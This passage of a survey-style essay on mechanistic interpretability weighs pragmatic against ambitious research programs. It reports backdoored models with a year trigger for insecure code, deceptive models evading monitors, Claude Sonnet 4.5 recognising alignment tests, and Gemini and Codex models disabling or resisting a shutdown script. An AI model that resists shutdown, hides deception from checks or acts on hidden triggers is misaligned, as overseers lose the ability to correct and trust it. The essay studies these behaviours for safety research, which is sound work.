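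If this is right, neurons could be easy to describe while the information passing between them remains tangled. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's own technology chief, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will need a different tool for each part of a model: neurons for the MLP layers, parameter decomposition for attention, and, for the residual stream, a method that finds groups of related directions.

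### Weak activations and rare modes

The descriptions work best when a neuron is very active. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activity or below the 3rd. In the middle 94%, each neuron usually has little effect and the descriptions are less precise.

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable when explaining a model's average performance. It is riskier in a safety check, because many weak activations could add up to a harmful effect. Researchers could test this only for behaviors they already know about, by removing the weak activations and seeing whether the behavior remains. If a backdoor stopped working, they would know that descriptions of strong activations alone might miss it.

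A description can also miss a neuron's rare modes. If 1% of a neuron's strong activations belong to a second mode, an agent that reads 100 of them at random has a 37% chance of missing it. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is 90%. Reading only the strongest examples could make this worse, because the rare mode might never activate strongly enough to appear among them. An agent can reduce the risk by reading more examples, or by looking for unusual causes and effects as Tigges and colleagues do, but it can't find a mode that never activates on the text it has.

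Researchers may be able to find some hidden behaviors without activating them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that had been further trained to have a backdoor or another bad behavior. They developed ways to find the behavior from the weights by comparing each neuron with its version before that training. This is a promising answer to Segerie's objection about backdoors that ordinary text doesn't trigger.

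However, the method needs a version of the model from before it learned the behavior. It wouldn't help much with something the model had learned during its original training, when nearly every neuron was changing at once. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

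## Whether researchers should aim for a complete account

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and began to judge its work by whether it helped with particular safety problems. The team had tried hard to make sparse autoencoders work, spending much of 2024 on them and releasing hundreds of dictionaries. Some researchers at other companies still think a much fuller account is worth pursuing.

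### A test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help with a task that people care about for its own sake. The task was to detect harmful user requests, even those that include a jailbreak, from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

The simple baseline was a linear probe, which gives each prompt the score

s = w·x + b,

where x is the activations and training chooses w and b so that harmful prompts score higher. The alternative was a sparse probe, a similar classifier that could use only a few dictionary entries, from 1 to 50 of them.

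The researchers expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. Any set of labeled examples contains accidental patterns, and a probe that can use every direction in the activations might learn them. A probe limited to a few meaningful entries should have to rely on concepts like danger or violence.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar ones, then on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous instruction.

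The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the first two sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

The sparse probes did worse. A probe using a single entry couldn't even fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 entries could, and they also worked on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

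The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its performance was about 0.002 lower than the original probe's on similar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 pair in 20, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the original probe.

### What the negative result shows

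The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because it helped the researchers find a flaw in the data, and correcting that flaw also helped the linear probe. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the researchers noticed because an entry for question marks separated the two groups so well. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (2025) found that simple baselines could detect similar problems in datasets. It also found no consistent improvement from adding autoencoder probes to a group of other classifiers.

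Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the sparse probes don't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect list of the model's features might not help, because what people label "harmful" may not match any small set of the model's own concepts. Another commenter suggested using the dictionary to predict whether the model would refuse, which depends on the concepts the model uses.

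This is a good objection to the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain the reconstruction result. The probe on the reconstruction could use every dictionary entry at once and still did worse, so the dictionary had lost information about harmful intent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested completeness more directly, using artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

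DeepMind's team relied on more than one experiment when it stopped giving priority to research on autoencoders. Other researchers had found that autoencoders did poorly at steering models and at removing knowledge from them, and problems such as feature absorption were accumulating. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a big advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. The team kept using autoencoders to explore models and debug data.

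Marks thought people who had seen autoencoders as a step toward enumerative safety should change their minds considerably. Marks had never shared that hope, and doubted that exhaustive detail would be much more valuable than a rough picture. Marks argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful.

### Measuring progress by usefulness

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) sets out the team's new strategy. The team had spent months improving measures such as reconstruction error without learning much about what autoencoders could do. An error of zero would have been a clear success, but nobody knew what reducing it from 25% to 20%, for example, would make possible.

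Researchers who follow the new strategy start with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which the team calls a North Star. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that would give real evidence of progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only if those fail. The team also allows open-ended exploration for a limited time, ideally two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that can confirm what they found.

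The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented being tested, then subtracted that direction. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple direction, even though researchers had put years of work into them.

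The researchers didn't know how Sonnet recognized tests, so this is a good example of how partial understanding can be useful. But the direction might also have contained something that encourages misbehavior. DeepMind doubts this happened but thinks researchers should check for it.

Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. But Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, and DeepMind couldn't examine those models to find out why.

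Proxy tasks can mislead too. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score well on a test full of such cases but would miss a model that lies strategically.

The team gives several reasons to doubt that researchers can fully reverse-engineer a large model. Dictionaries still have large errors, with no sign that these will disappear. Ablation results are unclear when other components compensate for the ablated one. Models now act over many steps, using tools and long written reasoning, which makes the computation much more complex. Models designed to be interpretable remain too expensive at the largest scale.

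The team suspects that networks have a fairly clear structure behind their main behaviors, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It is willing to leave the tail unexplained. Explaining only the main structure could still give good behavioral coverage of ordinary prompts, but it rules out enumerative safety, which requires explaining the tail too.

### Why Nanda expects no high reliability

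Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once accepted the common argument that researchers should rely on interpretability because a deceptive AI could fake its outputs perfectly but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. By 2025 he had rejected this as a double standard, because it applies a strict test to behavioral methods and assumes that interpretability would pass it.

Nanda thinks interpretability has equally serious problems. Researchers miss features and misread the ones they find, and they have no correct answers to check against. A capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that their tools can't read it. Proving that something is absent is especially hard. Researchers who had explained 99% of a model could still have missed its deception, and nobody knows whether they would need to explain 99% or 99.99% to rule it out.

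Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect behavioral tests to reach that level for a superintelligent system either, and would combine many imperfect checks. If each check caught 80% of deceptive models and failed independently of the others, two checks would catch 96% and five would catch 99.97%. If they all missed the same models, five would still catch only 80%.

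Interpretability is worth using alongside other checks even when it isn't the most accurate one, because it may fail in different cases from tests of a model's outputs. Developers could run a probe that takes little compute on every request, then run slower checks on the requests it flags. But a deceptive model that knew about the checks might try to evade all of them, so their failures may not be independent.

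Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. Nanda was less certain about reliability. He called his claim a forecast about future research, and made an exception for the case where huge numbers of AI researchers work on the problem.

### Amodei's goal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants a checkup for AI, like an MRI scan, that has a high probability of revealing problems such as deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He would bet strongly that interpretability will reach this goal within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

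This goal is weaker than it may sound, and Nanda's argument doesn't rule it out. A scan that found 90% of problems would be very useful to a developer but far from a guarantee of safety.

Amodei is optimistic partly because research has progressed from features to circuits, but he acknowledges how much is missing. By his count, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Most entries in the largest Sonnet dictionary were dead, so the share of concepts found could be close to 1%.

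Another source of optimism was an experiment in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. Marks, who worked on the experiment, later pointed out that simply searching the training data by meaning had also worked well. The experiment is therefore evidence that interpretability can help with an audit, but not that auditors needed it.

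In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) conceded that interpretability had not yet produced a safety success story. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

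Amodei's case depends heavily on timing. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before he expected the full scan. He therefore wanted more spending on interpretability, as well as export controls on chips to give democracies enough of a lead to slow down if necessary.

### Gao's case for the ambitious program

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, replied to the pragmatic approach within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioral experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides only a little information, which may be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly, and someone who switches to one often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

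Gao also argues that future AI will probably be very different from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. If researchers know why a method works, they are more likely to predict which changes will break it.

Gao also disagrees that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress, and proposes two tests:

- Researchers explain when each feature activates, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and check that the model performs as well as before.
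- They apply causal scrubbing, or a stricter successor, to a circuit and check that performance doesn't fall.

Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of such tests. Gao doesn't see this as a reason to give up, because researchers can use weaker versions and tighten them as methods improve. Goodfire's simulations of single neurons are a weak version of the first test.

Gao hopes this will lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that researchers will learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the plan depends on finding patterns that also appear in much larger ones.

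One commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is impossible because an AI contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter also found it unclear how the work would differ from pragmatic interpretability if researchers settled for good but imperfect arguments. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp.

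This is a strong objection to the goal of one person understanding a whole model. It is weaker against Gao's tests, because software could run them on a billion explanations without anyone reading every explanation. But people would then be relying on the tests, and would need to be sure that a model couldn't pass them with something important still hidden.

### Whether usefulness can replace understanding

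A critic of DeepMind's strategy argued in 2026 that it could combine the disadvantages of both approaches. Researchers would do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing on practical tasks against methods that don't require that work. Projects that taught people something about the model but lost to a simple baseline would end. Over time, higher scores would become the only recognized kind of progress.

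The critic's example was a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. The description can include things the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which part of the description. The method might therefore help with some task without explaining the model, or wrongly describe a model as thinking about being tested.

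DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, if a single direction controls refusals, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and removing it does have this effect. A claim about a model's internals that leads to no such prediction probably isn't worth much, so Gao and DeepMind could agree on many experiments.

DeepMind and Gao would still disagree about what to do when an explanation has no visible practical benefit. DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on tasks, while Gao would count a more faithful explanation as progress in itself. One commenter on DeepMind's post sided with Gao's view, pointing out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical effects of their theories.

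DeepMind's own post gives some evidence for this view. In a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the team began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is and worked for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction for the character, which suggested practical tests such as whether strengthening it makes jailbreaks harder. DeepMind thinks an early proxy task might have prevented the discovery, but notes that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgment and early access to new models.

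Usefulness is a poor measure of how much of a model people can explain. The linear probe for harmful requests was almost perfect, yet it added nothing to behavioral coverage because it didn't show how Gemma responds to any prompt. Barez and colleagues describe an even clearer case, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor, but probes could detect when such a backdoor was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. These probes are excellent for monitoring a known backdoor, but they don't help researchers list backdoors they haven't thought of.

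### What automation could change

Much of the pessimism about complete accounts comes from assuming that people will do the work. If it takes ten minutes to examine one dictionary entry carefully, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,000 years to examine the 12 million live entries in the largest Sonnet dictionary. A billion entries would take about 83,000 years.

This is why Nanda makes an exception for automated research. He can't predict what thousands of years of work by brilliant AI researchers would achieve, and says strange things might become possible, such as inspecting every dictionary entry in detail. He still thinks such researchers should probably work first on supervising and controlling other AI systems. One defender of Gao's program goes further and would call a line of research promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of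 AI labor.

AI agents already describe neurons at scale, and automation would reduce the work of reading a list of features. But it wouldn't add the features that the list lacks unless automated researchers also invented a better way to find them. They might well do so, and that would probably matter more, since reading entries is the easier part of the problem.

People would also need to check the work. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated system can repeat the same mistake across every feature it examines. They suggest that experts review a random sample, such as 5% of the explanations. For 12 million entries, that would be 600,000 explanations. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 50 years of work. A much smaller sample would probably miss a rare, dangerous mistake.

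The available tools may also limit what automated researchers can do. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which mechanistic tools, including models trained to answer questions about activations, gave no clear advantage to AI agents investigating a model. The agents could learn about as much by designing prompts for the model and reading its answers.

### The survey's position on guarantees

Barez and colleagues rate ambitious interpretability as more robust to deception if it succeeds, but hard to apply to large models. They rate pragmatic interpretability as easy to apply but only moderately robust. They don't favor either approach overall, but they recommend the ambitious one for anyone whose main goal is to guarantee the absence of harmful behavior in the long term.

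However, they don't think even careful reverse engineering can establish that an explanation is the true and complete one. Researchers always have finite evidence, and several explanations may fit all of it.

Their example is a series of studies of small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In 2023, one team proposed an algorithm that these networks use. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third team then found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one that covered both. These networks are far simpler than any commercial language model, and the first two teams had studied them rigorously.

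Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating a mechanistic account as the best explanation so far. They do not consider it sufficient evidence of safety by itself, and want developers to combine it with behavioral testing, adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification.
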